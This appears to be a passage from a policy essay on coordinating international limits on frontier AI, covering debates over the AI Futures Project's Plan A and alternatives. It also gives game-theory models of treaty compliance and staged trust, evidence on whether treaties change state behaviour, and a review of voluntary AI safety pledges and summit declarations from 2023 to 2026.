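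Some other critics argue that no deal is possible because China will not accept second place and the United States will accept only first, as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. Mowshowitz agrees that it would be difficult to find terms both would accept, but replies that parties often reach a deal when the gains are large, and that during the COVID-19 pandemic governments quickly did things that had looked impossible weeks before. The pandemic shows that governments can change course quickly in an emergency, but it is weaker evidence that two rivals would accept inspections for eleven years.

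By Friedman's account, the authors individually put the chance of the plan happening at between 3% and 15%. They also estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. In the story, the agreement has to last from 2029 to 2040, so even once signed, it would have only about even odds of lasting long enough.

Friedman would start with narrower measures, such as crisis hotlines, notifications between governments and limited access to civilian data centres, and treat *Plan A* as a distant possible endpoint. This is close to the gradual approach. Governments would not have to settle the whole balance of power at once, but in *Plan A*'s default timeline they would have only until 2030 to complete the stages.

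### Open research and many companies

Under *Plan A*, governments decide what to restrict by looking at each other's research. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) describes the rule as letting everyone see anything an AI researcher can see and run any experiment an AI researcher can run. This would include training code and the designs of new models, but conversations between customers and AI systems would remain private. A government that disliked what it saw could raise the matter and perhaps negotiate a ban.

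The authors expect this to weaken the race between companies. A better algorithm gives a company an advantage over its rivals. If every algorithm became public, companies would gain much less from rushing to find the next one. Dozens of companies around the world could also catch up, so no small group would control the only advanced AI. Outsiders could check whether a company had trained a hidden loyalty or bias into its models.

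Companies would not publish the parameters, or weights, of their most capable models. A secret programme could use published weights to save years of work, and users could remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The openness therefore applies more to knowledge about AI than to the most powerful systems.

One reader of the AI Futures Project's launch post argued against publishing research. If somebody discovered a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, publication would give the method to the whole world, and controls on large data centres would no longer help. The reader wanted to limit advanced research to people with security clearances, and to have China and the United States place officials in each other's laboratories.

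The project replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe, although it was open to stricter rules if they had political support. Another commenter pointed out that under the reader's alternative, if only the American and Chinese governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could use it without the other finding out. Openness makes such knowledge easier to spread, but avoids confining it to the two governments most able to exploit it.

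Open research also creates a great deal of evidence that someone has to interpret. If a count of chips shows a discrepancy, an official has to decide whether it is a clerical error or the first sign of a secret programme. The project's own accounts of how the plan could fail include cases where the monitoring works but people dismiss the warning, such as when regulators defer too much to companies or leaders approve a flawed safety case because they want it to be sound.

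The proposal's main protection against this is that so many people would see the same evidence. A regulator would find it harder to ignore a dangerous experiment if scientists in other countries could repeat it. But those scientists could not compel a government to act on their findings, and the agreement's incentives mostly punish cheating and do much less about an honest mistake that suits everyone involved.

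### Computers that a rival can destroy

*Plan A* lets the world's computing power grow enormously. This makes a collapse of the deal more dangerous, because countries that went back to racing would have far more chips than in 2029. Tom Davidson, a critic of the plan, calls this the "dry tinder" problem. If a shortage of chips would have kept AI from improving itself very quickly without a deal, the years of building under *Plan A* would remove that obstacle, and the deal would have caused the rapid self-improvement it was supposed to prevent.

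The proposed safeguard is "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side builds its new data centres where the other could easily reach them. In the story, China builds in Canada and the United States builds in Mongolia, and the host countries receive payments, jobs and a share of the new AI economy. If the deal broke down, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese data centres, and China would destroy its own chips to stop the United States from taking them. The American data centres in Mongolia would be exposed in the same way. A rival could also hold a switch that disables the chips. The aim is to return both countries roughly to where they stood before the deal, so that neither gains from breaking it.

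The arrangement resembles nuclear deterrence, which is relatively stable when each side has weapons that can survive a first strike. These data centres, however, are deliberately vulnerable, and Friedman warns that this could encourage a government to seize or sabotage them first, or to destroy its own chips during a false alarm. A country that had secretly moved a small part of its hardware would also have much to gain if everyone else lost theirs.

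Friedman also objects that the plan treats Canada and Mongolia as convenient locations, though each has its own interests. Voters in either country may not want to host buildings placed there because a foreign army could reach them. Mowshowitz thinks the money would overcome that reluctance.

*Plan A by AI 2040* questions the dry tinder argument's premise that a faster race would be more dangerous, because researchers would have learned more about alignment by the time the race started. This is a fair point if the deal fails late, after several years of successful research. If it fails in 2032, there would be many more chips but little new knowledge.

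It would be simpler not to build the extra data centres. Another reader of the launch post suggested heavily restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve slowly, and guessed that this might gain 15 to 30 years. But the plan would then lose much of the economic growth that is supposed to keep voters and governments supporting it, and many of the AI researchers that are supposed to solve alignment.

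### Scaling up or stopping

*Plan A* sketches an almost complete halt, which the authors call Plan S, for "shut it all down". They think it could turn out to be the better choice. They prefer *Plan A* because they judge that no agreement is likely to hold for several decades and that more capable AI can safely help with alignment before the pause. People who doubt either judgment have a reason to prefer Plan S.

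In remarks quoted by Mowshowitz, Nate Soares of MIRI calls *Plan A* the best concrete vision of a positive future that anyone has written. But he expects people who use AI to help with alignment work to settle on wrong answers and press ahead when they should stop. He thinks the plan is most likely to succeed by producing evidence alarming enough to persuade leaders to adopt a halt.

The economist Maxwell Tabarrok objects from the other side, asking what anyone could have learned about making today's models safe if development had stopped in 2023. He argues that safety has so far improved along with capability, partly because customers want AI that does what they ask, and that a pause would sacrifice useful technology and property rights without a clear idea of what the extra time was for. Larsen replies that *Plan A* recommends scaling up quickly to the level of human experts and pausing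 only then. This answers the objection for most of the 2030s, when the story describes cures for diseases and very rapid growth, but the plan still stops all training of new models in 2029.

Tabarrok's objection is stronger against a 20-year ban, depending on what the ban covers. Miotti's prohibition targets superintelligence, so it could still allow AI that helps doctors or programmers. But nobody knows exactly how capable a model can become before further training produces superintelligence, so a cautious limit would also rule out some harmless, useful systems.

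Much of this debate rests on a disagreement about how fast AI will develop. If superintelligence is decades away, all these plans impose large burdens for little benefit. Mowshowitz accepts this, and says that people who do not expect superintelligence soon should openly oppose *Plan A* on that ground. The writer Ramez Naam does so, and adds that the plan's controls on chips and research are authoritarian in practice, despite the authors' intentions.

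### Where the plans agree and conflict

A government could begin any of these plans by restricting the most dangerous training at home. Miotti wants an American ban first, and the Scramble lets the United States start before China joins. Kokotajlo now also thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. Kokotajlo believes Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that slowing the Americans would slow the Chinese too. None of the plans requires a permanent international institution before imposing limits, and each depends on advanced AI needing large numbers of chips that inspectors can find.

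The proposals disagree about what to do next. ControlAI would keep the limit in place for 20 years, while the AI Futures Project would start raising it in the early 2030s. The Scramble leaves the length of the halt to whoever negotiates the durable agreement. *Plan A* also needs dependable monitoring within a year or two of the deal, so it urgently needs the research that the Scramble would postpone. Friedman notes that, by the project's own assessment, core parts of that work have not started or are behind schedule.

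The order matters because some of these steps are hard to undo. A country that begins with a ban can later resume training, but if it begins with *Plan A* and then changes its mind, it cannot make published algorithms secret again and would have to persuade dozens of new companies, instead of a handful, to stop.

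## Why the order of commitments might matter

Gradual plans and plans that begin with a halt are based on opposite guesses about how a modest first agreement affects the chances of a demanding one. Supporters of gradual plans think each small success makes the next step easier, while critics think a weak agreement can take the place of a strong one. Either could be right, and some simple arithmetic helps show when.

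### What small steps can achieve

States usually build deep cooperation in stages. An agreement may cover a few subjects and later add others, begin with a few members and admit more, or start as a declaration and become law.

One reason to start with voluntary commitments is that governments can learn from them before they bind themselves. A government that accepts a binding limit on AI training has to guess what it will be giving up years later, when the technology will have changed. If states voluntarily agreed to report large training runs, for example, they might discover after a year that they were counting compute differently, or that companies were splitting one run into two to stay below the reporting threshold. Officials could correct the definitions in a voluntary agreement at their next meeting, whereas correcting a treaty could require every member's legislature to approve an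 amendment.

Pledges are also quick to make. *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, which draws lessons for other treaties from the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, lists two main disadvantages of treaties: negotiations can fail or produce an unworkable text, and they cost a lot while any benefits arrive much later. A summit pledge largely avoids both problems. But governments can agree on one quickly partly because it requires so little of them, so a quick pledge is poor evidence that they would accept more.

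The economist Thomas Schelling gave a different argument for small steps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). In his example, two parties each promise to give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other does. Whoever pays second could keep the money instead, so neither wants to pay first. If they split the sum into many small contributions, each can test the other's good faith at little risk, and a party that cheats early loses the later exchanges. The last contribution still carries a small risk.

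Some parts of an AI agreement would be easy to divide this way. Two countries could put their chips under monitoring one data centre at a time, each waiting for the other to do the same before opening the next. Research secrets are harder to divide, because a country that reveals an important algorithm cannot take it back if the other side then reveals nothing.

### How a weak first step can get in the way

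Public demand for action comes and goes. After a frightening accident, voters and legislators might support a treaty they would have ignored a year earlier. If leaders respond with a declaration, they may use up that support without changing what anyone builds.

The World Health Organization's voluntary code on recruiting health workers from abroad shows that a pledge can have little effect. *Empirically evaluating the WHO global code of practice on the international recruitment* surveyed informed people in four high-income countries eleven months after the code's adoption and again four years after it. Both times, most reported that the code had led to no significant change in policy or regulation. The later result is stronger evidence against gradualism, which predicts that a pledge will gain force with practice. The study explains the lack of impact partly by noting that such agreements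 need incentives that match the participants' interests, institutions that promote compliance, and well-funded groups that push for it, all of which a summit declaration on AI could easily lack.

A weak agreement can also give companies and states an interest in keeping it weak. Companies would build their testing and reporting around the first set of rules, and a company that already met a voluntary standard would have a reason to oppose a stricter one. Shaffer and Pollack argue in *Hard v. Soft Law* that binding and non-binding instruments often work against each other, although most scholars had treated them as alternatives or complements. For instance, a state that disliked a proposed limit on training could sponsor a looser declaration in another forum and then cite it as proof that the limit was unnecessary.

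Early stages also take time. If a plan has three preparatory stages of 18 months each, its binding stage begins after four and a half years, even without delays. But going straight to a treaty can also waste time. Poirier and Hoffman, in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, warn that negotiating and implementing treaties may draw attention away from more important initiatives.

All these objections depend on what governments would have done otherwise. If nobody would have signed a treaty, a declaration does no harm by taking its place. Declarations do the most harm in a crisis, when a stronger agreement may briefly be possible but a plan designed for calmer times could lead governments to ask for too little.

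### When keeping an agreement pays

Game theory offers a way to work out whether two governments would keep a limit once they had agreed on it. Each government decides in every period, say a year, whether to observe the limit or secretly break it:

- If both observe it, each gets a payoff of 3, called R for the reward of cooperating.
- A government that cheats while the other complies gets 5, called T for temptation.
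- Once the cheating comes to light the agreement collapses, and each gets 1 in every later period, called P for punishment.

A government usually cares less about the next period than about this one. Let w be the weight it gives the next period, between 0 and 1. Keeping the agreement for good is then worth

3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

Cheating now brings 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worth

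5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The weight reflects both patience and the chance that the agreement will survive. A government that values next year at 90% of this year, but sees a 40% chance that the agreement will end for some other reason, has a weight of 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, which is just enough for it to keep the agreement.

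Slow detection makes cheating more attractive. If nobody notices the cheating for two periods, a government that cheats collects 5 twice before the agreement collapses. The condition for complying becomes w² ≥ 0.5, so the weight has to be at least about 0.71. The government with a weight of 0.54 would now cheat, although its character, the payoffs and the eventual punishment have not changed.

Faster detection of violations is a good argument for the usual gradual order. If governments exchange information and practise inspections before they accept limits, they will probably catch violations sooner, which gives even less patient governments a reason to keep the agreement. A plan that starts with a halt would at first rely on slower detection, when the parties also trust each other least.

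Agreements become harder to enforce as they become more demanding. *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) measures an agreement's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Its model has two countries that would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement, and that value a gain in the next period at 0.95 of the same gain now. As the agreed tariff cut gets larger, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. Two periods of retaliation are enough to deter cheating on a 5% cut, but even permanent retaliation cannot deter cheating on a cut of more than about 37%.

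The commitments in a phased roadmap are designed to become more demanding, so penalties that are strong enough for the first stages may be too weak for later ones. Two governments could exchange accurate reports on their data centres for five years because neither had much to gain from lying. If they then banned large training runs, each would have much more to gain from cheating, and their record of honest reporting would not reduce that incentive.

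### When one side can win outright

The repeated-game argument depends on cheaters facing consequences later. A race to superintelligence could break this condition, because the winner might gain an advantage that nobody could take away.

A larger prize alone makes cooperation harder. If cheating brings 101 instead of 5, the required weight rises to (101 − 3)/(101 − 1) = 0.98, and few governments are that confident about the future of any agreement. The condition cannot be met if retaliation no longer hurts the cheater. Suppose cheating brings only 5, but leaves the winner strong enough to get 3 in every later period whatever the others do. P then equals R, and the required weight is (5 − 3)/(5 − 3) = 1. Every government gives the future a weight below 1, so all of them would cheat. Faster detection would help only if it let the others respond before the cheater won the race.

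The calculation changes if the winner might lose control of what it builds. At a weight of 0.9, keeping the agreement is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 in total. A government that valued winning at 100, counting all its later benefits, would race if it was sure of keeping control. If it valued losing control at −100, it would prefer the agreement once it put the chance of losing control above 35%, because the expected value of racing would fall below 30.

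These numbers are invented, but they show why Scher and colleagues rely on leaders coming to fear superintelligence. But a government's estimate of the risk could also fall. If a laboratory reported good progress on alignment, its government might lower its estimate of the chance of losing control from 40% to 20%, and the agreement would become less attractive.

### Testing trust at low stakes

Even a government that prefers mutual restraint may not start, because it fears that the other side would take advantage. Suppose that mutual cooperation brings it a gain of 1, being cheated costs it 2, and making no agreement brings 0. If p is the chance that the other side is trustworthy, full cooperation is worth

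p × 1 − (1 − p) × 2,

which is positive only when p is above two thirds. At even odds, the expected result is −0.5, so the government refuses.

Now the two sides split the bargain and begin with a tenth of the stakes. If the partner is honest, the two sides complete the remaining nine tenths and the total gain is still 1. If the partner cheats straight away, the government stops there and loses only 0.2. If the partner is equally likely to be honest or to cheat, the sequence is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.4. The government could start even if the probability that the partner is honest were as low as one sixth.

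The economist Joel Watson developed this idea in models published in 1999 and 2002. In those models, two partners who both prefer cooperation can reach it no matter how pessimistic they are at first, if the stakes start low enough and grow over time.

But a cheat who plans ahead may comply in the small round and cheat only in the large one. The government then gains 0.1 in the small round and loses 1.8 in the large one.

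| Approach, with even odds that the partner is honest | Result with an honest partner | Result with a cheat | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at once | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| A tenth first, and the cheat acts at once | 1 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| A tenth first, and the cheat waits | 1 | −1.7 | −0.35 |

Most cheats have good reason to wait. If a cheat gains whatever its victim loses, it gains 0.2 by cheating in the first round. If it waits, it gains 0.1 in the first round and 1.8 by cheating in the large one. It should cheat early only if it thinks the chance of reaching the large round is below about 6%. The government should refuse to start if it thinks more than about 53% of cheats would wait.

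A small first round of commitments is better at exposing incompetence than deceit. It could reveal that a government's agencies cannot count chips, or that its companies ignore it. But a government that planned to hide a data centre once the limits came into force would submit good reports until then. The MIRI pathway is vulnerable to this because it moves from voluntary exchanges to a complete set of binding limits in a single stage.

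Schelling's remedy is to divide the bargain into instalments. With ten equal steps, the government never risks more than 0.2 at a time. If the other side cheats at the last step, the government loses 0.2 after gaining 0.9 from the nine honest rounds. If the other side is as likely to cheat as to be honest, the arrangement is worth at least 0.4 to the government on average, whenever the cheating happens. An AI treaty could do this by lowering its compute threshold a little every year or by bringing a tenth of each side's chips under monitoring at a time.

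Giving up computing power in stages limits the gain from cheating only if no single stage is decisive. Ten equal cuts in computing power may not reduce the danger equally. If a country could reach superintelligence with the last tenth of its chips, it would gain as much by cheating in the last round as by cheating from the start.

### Beginning with the most committed states

A plan can also start with few members. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) argue that an organisation that begins with a few committed states and admits others later can end up with deeper cooperation than one that includes everyone from the beginning.

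For example, suppose five states prefer rules with strictness levels of 9, 8, 4, 3 and 2 out of 10. If all five write the rules together by majority vote, they will settle on about 4, the middle preference. If the two strictest states start alone, they can set the level at 8 and require every newcomer to accept it. The state that prefers 4 may still join if the benefits of membership are large enough, but it cannot then outvote the two founders.

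The founders can lose their advantage once all five states have joined, because the three that prefer weaker rules then have a majority and can bring the level down to 4. The founders could prevent this by requiring four votes out of five for any change, but they would have to write that rule before the others joined. The same rule would make it hard to lower a compute threshold as algorithms improved.

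In their 1996 article, Downs and colleagues suggest that a club of states that rarely need to break the rules could set and enforce a higher standard, and that this might more than make up for leaving others out. They note that many deeply cooperative organisations have few members, while large ones tend to agree on little. But they say they do not know whether states have to choose between tackling a problem aggressively and including everyone.

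The states most willing to accept limits on AI may not be the ones building the most advanced systems. On many other problems, a group of willing states can do some good alone, for example by cutting its own pollution. But if countries without frontier developers banned superintelligence, the danger could remain almost unchanged. They would need a way to pressure countries outside the group, which is why eva b's plan for middle powers gives its founding members trade penalties to use. If the United States and China go first instead, the group includes the main developers but may not include the governments most committed to strict rules.

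Early members do not always attract others. *Latent influence networks in global environmental politics* used a statistical model to estimate how the American ratification of the UN climate convention in 1992 affected other powerful states' decisions up to 2000. The ratification changed their estimated chances of joining several treaties, including some on other subjects such as landmines, and in some cases lowered them. These are a model's predictions about what would have happened, but they are a reason not to assume that one prominent ratification will lead to others.

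### Whether binding treaties change behaviour

All these sequences lead towards binding limits, on the assumption that such limits change what states do. Steven Hoffman and colleagues tested this assumption for treaties in general in a 2022 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*.

The project took ten years. Hoffman writes at Democracy Without Borders that the team searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and found 224 studies that quantified a treaty's impact. They considered only treaties among more than two countries. One study might measure child mortality and another trade flows, so to combine them the team converted each result into a z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by the uncertainty around it. The disadvantage is that a z-statistic measures how clearly an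 effect differs from zero, not how large it is, so a tiny effect in a huge data set can score higher than a large effect in a small one.

Only treaties on trade and finance showed consistent evidence of achieving their aims. The team found no measurable overall effect for treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues or security. Some results were negative. For example, studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to worse human rights practices and more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign such treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing they will face few consequences for ignoring them.

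Outside trade and finance, the only feature of a treaty's design that seemed to help was enforcement, which includes financial sanctions and expulsion from treaty bodies. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency had no measurable benefit. The team had planned this comparison in advance, listing enforcement, policy field and the number of countries involved as things to compare in its published protocol, *International law's effects on health and its social determinants*.

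The result on transparency poses a problem for gradual roadmaps, which usually begin with it. One possible explanation, based on the repeated game, is that quick detection supports an agreement only if a penalty follows. Without enforcement, a party caught cheating has little to lose. Transparency could still help prepare for a later stage that has penalties, but these findings give much less support to a plan that stops at transparency.

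Smaller negotiations also seemed to produce more effective treaties. Treaties negotiated through economic organisations such as the OECD and the World Trade Organization (WTO) had measurable effects, while those from UN agencies did not. Poirier and Hoffman think large groups may weaken a text until everyone can accept it. That would favour a plan that starts with a few states. But the economic organisations mostly deal with trade and finance, where treaties work better anyway, so the effect of the forum is hard to separate from that of the subject.

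The studies found larger effects when they measured from signing than from ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that the contact and social pressure of negotiating may matter more than the legal duty. If so, governments could get much of the benefit of a treaty before it bound anyone, and a long wait for ratification would do less harm than it seems to. Alternatively, governments may change their policies first and sign once the treaty requires nothing new of them, in which case signing did not cause the change.

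### Problems with the statistics

The effects of treaties are very hard to measure because states choose which ones to join. A government that already treats prisoners well has little reason to avoid a treaty against torture, so members may torture less than non-members even if the treaty had no effect.

Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016), in *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, show how badly this can mislead researchers. As a placebo test, they took 94 statistical analyses from 16 published studies on subjects with little or no connection to trade, such as literacy and torture, and added membership of the WTO or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), to each as a factor. At the significance level they used, chance alone should have produced nine or ten apparent effects. They found more than three times as many, in about 34% of the analyses.

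They repeated the test with a treaty on trade in endangered species, which should have even less influence on such outcomes. Joining it appeared to reduce infant mortality by 8.1% and the probability of political instability by 43%. The usual statistical corrections did not solve the problem and sometimes created false results where there had been none.

One of the largest beneficial effects that Hoffman's team found in their review was an apparent reduction in child labour after countries joined GATT. But the placebo tests produced very similar results, such as an apparent fall in torture among GATT and WTO members, so the finding is not a good reason to conclude that tariff agreements protect children. It is more plausible that trade treaties increase trade, because the mechanism is obvious, but willing countries joining first could exaggerate that effect too.

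The bias usually makes treaties look more effective than they are, which would make the weak results in the other fields even more discouraging. But it can also make treaties look less effective. If abusive governments sign human rights treaties to improve their image, the members will look bad however much the treaty achieves. This could partly explain the apparent harm from the children's rights convention.

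Other researchers think treaties are more effective. In *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, part of a debate about an International Monetary Fund rule on payments between countries, Simmons and Hopkins (2005) accept that treaties attract states already inclined to comply. But they argue that a treaty can also hold those states to their promises, so evidence of selection does not show that the treaty had no effect. In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Simmons combines statistics with case studies and finds that ratification improves human rights on average, especially in countries that are neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where citizens have both a reason to use a treaty against their government and some chance of succeeding. An average over all countries could hide the effect in this group.

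The review by Hoffman's team also covers only the treaties that researchers had studied quantitatively, out of more than 250,000 in existence. In some fields the evidence may be too thin to reveal a real benefit. Enforcement was also not randomly assigned to treaties, and states may accept penalties mainly when they already intend to comply. Adding penalties to an AI treaty therefore might not make it as effective as the treaties that have them now.

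The evidence is still strong enough to shift the burden of proof. A treaty on frontier AI would probably resemble a security agreement more than a tariff agreement, and security is one of the fields where the team found no measurable effect. But like a trade agreement, the treaty could give members something valuable that the others can withdraw, such as access to advanced chips.

### Why high compliance can mislead

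States obey most of the treaties they join, which might encourage supporters of gradual plans. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued that compliance was generally good even though states seldom punished violations. They attributed most violations to unclear rules, governments that lacked the means to comply, or unexpected social and economic changes. They therefore recommended clearer rules, technical and financial help, and more transparency.

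Downs and colleagues reply with a story about a school board member who wants to cut spending on music. She attends concerts in a district that has cut rehearsals by 75% and in one that has not. The orchestras make equally few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. She has not considered that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may be playing easier pieces.

States also choose which treaties to negotiate, and they rarely spend years on one they expect to break. The treaties that exist are therefore mostly ones that states find easy to keep. For example, the second strategic arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed their nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70%. High compliance with such an agreement is not evidence that the two countries would have complied with one that required deep cuts.

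Agreements that became more demanding often gained stronger enforcement too. When governments lowered trade barriers further in the 1990s, they also created the WTO and gave up the power to block rulings against themselves. Limits on how much oil tankers could discharge at sea worked poorly. Compliance became almost perfect after a new treaty required special ballast tanks, which inspectors could easily check, and allowed ports to detain ships without them. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day.

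The same test applies to the early stages of an AI roadmap. Submitting annual reports on time would show only that governments were willing to report. Delaying a planned training run, or giving outsiders access to a data centre that a government would have preferred to keep closed, would be more informative because the government would have given something up.

Downs and colleagues accept that enforcement does not explain everything. The large arms cuts at the end of the Cold War had no strong penalties behind them, although the collapse of the Soviet system makes it hard to know what the two sides would have done without a treaty. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have led to more cooperation than all efforts at enforcement and dispute resolution combined. They concentrate on enforcement because negotiators know roughly how to write a penalty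 into a treaty, but know much less about how to change what a government wants.

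## Voluntary pledges and first agreements on AI since 2023

Governments and companies have made enough voluntary commitments on AI to give some evidence on whether pledges lead to binding limits. Some predate the current concern about frontier models. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019, and 193 countries endorsed UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. Neither creates a legal duty, as Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* The pledges since 2023 deal more directly with the most capable models, and many come from the companies that build them.

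### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, seven companies including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made eight commitments to the White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to test models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect unreleased models from theft and reward outsiders who found flaws. They also promised to help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on what their models could do, study risks to society and apply AI to problems such as climate change. The commitments were to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, so they were nominally a first stage.

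The July version covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, so a company could release any number of models at the level of GPT-4 without breaking the pledge. In September the White House changed the scope to models more powerful than the company's own best.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the eight commitments, such as whether a company had asked outsiders to attack its models to find weaknesses. They gave a point for each indicator where they found enough evidence in what the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, equivalent to 25 of the 30 indicators. Apple scored lowest, with 13%, but it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

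The companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points. This is a problem for later stages of a roadmap, because a limit on training is much less useful if someone can steal a finished model.

But a zero means only that Wang and colleagues found no adequate public evidence. The companies had promised to report on their models' abilities and safety, but they hadn't promised to publish proof that they were keeping the other seven commitments. A company also has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. Some of the signatories hardly develop models. Meta, which scored zero, lets anyone download the weights of many of its models, and the commitment covered only unreleased ones.

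High scores can also mislead. One indicator gives a point for advancing AI safety research, which a company could earn with work it was already doing. The study has no comparison group of similar companies that stayed out, and no scores from before the pledge, so it cannot show that signing changed any company's behaviour. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all signed in the first round and took the top six places, each with at least 60%. They may have taken the pledge more seriously, or leading developers may just publish more.

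Wang and colleagues blame much of this uncertainty on how the White House designed the commitments, with no way to monitor them or tell the public about progress. They recommend that future pledges specify what evidence would show they were kept, fit each company's role in the industry, and require something like a public report after six months.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments were more specific. Sixteen companies made them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories came from several countries, including the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework would state what level of risk the company considered intolerable and how it would stay below that level. Each company also promised not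 to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. This was the closest a joint pledge by companies had come to a limit on training, although each company chose its own threshold.

METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, counted twelve of the twenty companies that had published a framework by the end of 2025: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mistral and the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI were not on METR's list. xAI had only a draft ready for the Paris summit. It promised a final version within three months, missed that date as well, and published one in August 2025. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed a separate set of domestic safety commitments.

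Publishing a framework is easier than telling whether a company follows it. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The commitments do not specify exactly when a company must publish such details, and nobody had the authority to settle the dispute.

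The promise to stop has also proved fragile. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge not to train a model unless it could show in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that such unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The argument from Downs and colleagues would predict this, since the pressure to abandon a pledge grows once keeping it becomes burdensome. Anthropic moved slightly back towards such commitments in November 2026, when it announced the 14-day wait, but the new pledge is much less burdensome than the old one might have been.

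### The White House Accord of 2026

Donald Trump's administration came late to voluntary commitments, setting up a government review of new frontier models in June 2026 that Fortune (2026) describes as voluntary collaboration with the companies. Trump had called off a signing event in May over an earlier draft, saying he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead" over China. That draft would have given the government 90 days with a model. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), the final order cut this to 30 after the industry objected. Competition with China can evidently weaken voluntary measures as well as binding ones.

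The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September 2026. Trump signed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The one-page accord came after a run of alarming safety failures, as Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 pledges, did not sign the accord.

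The government's AI task force started work in October. It told companies to report incidents and began a 120-day clock, according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four goals that Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting the news site Semafor, calls central. By 31 December 2026, each company has to form an internal team and hire an external auditor, both to monitor the safety of its models. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also set a January date for board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, as Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's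 AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

These terms improve on those of 2023 in one respect, because anyone can check whether a company has hired an auditor by the deadline. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor's work is useful. Companies choose their own auditors and must hire them a month before the standards are due, so the auditors may start before anyone has settled what they should check.

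The signatories already disagree about what the Accord is for. Its text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering whether to give it legal force. Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were already "accepting responsibility". The Accord could become the first draft of a law if Amodei's view prevails. Sacks's view leaves little to legislate, so the pledge would replace a law, as critics of gradual plans fear.

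### From Bletchley to Bridgetown

Governments have made their own pledges, mainly at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park in England. Two more texts followed in November 2026.

| Text | Who endorsed it | Who did not | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU | | Recognition that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm |
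| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | A promise to work on shared thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China and India | United States, Britain | Energy use, jobs and AI in the public interest |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations, including the United States, China and Britain | | Wider access to AI, skills and economic development |
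| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six countries and ten companies | United States, China, Google, Meta | Outside testing and shared alerts about serious incidents |
| Bridgetown Call, 23 November 2026 | Issued by the summit in Barbados | | Investment in AI capacity in the Global South |

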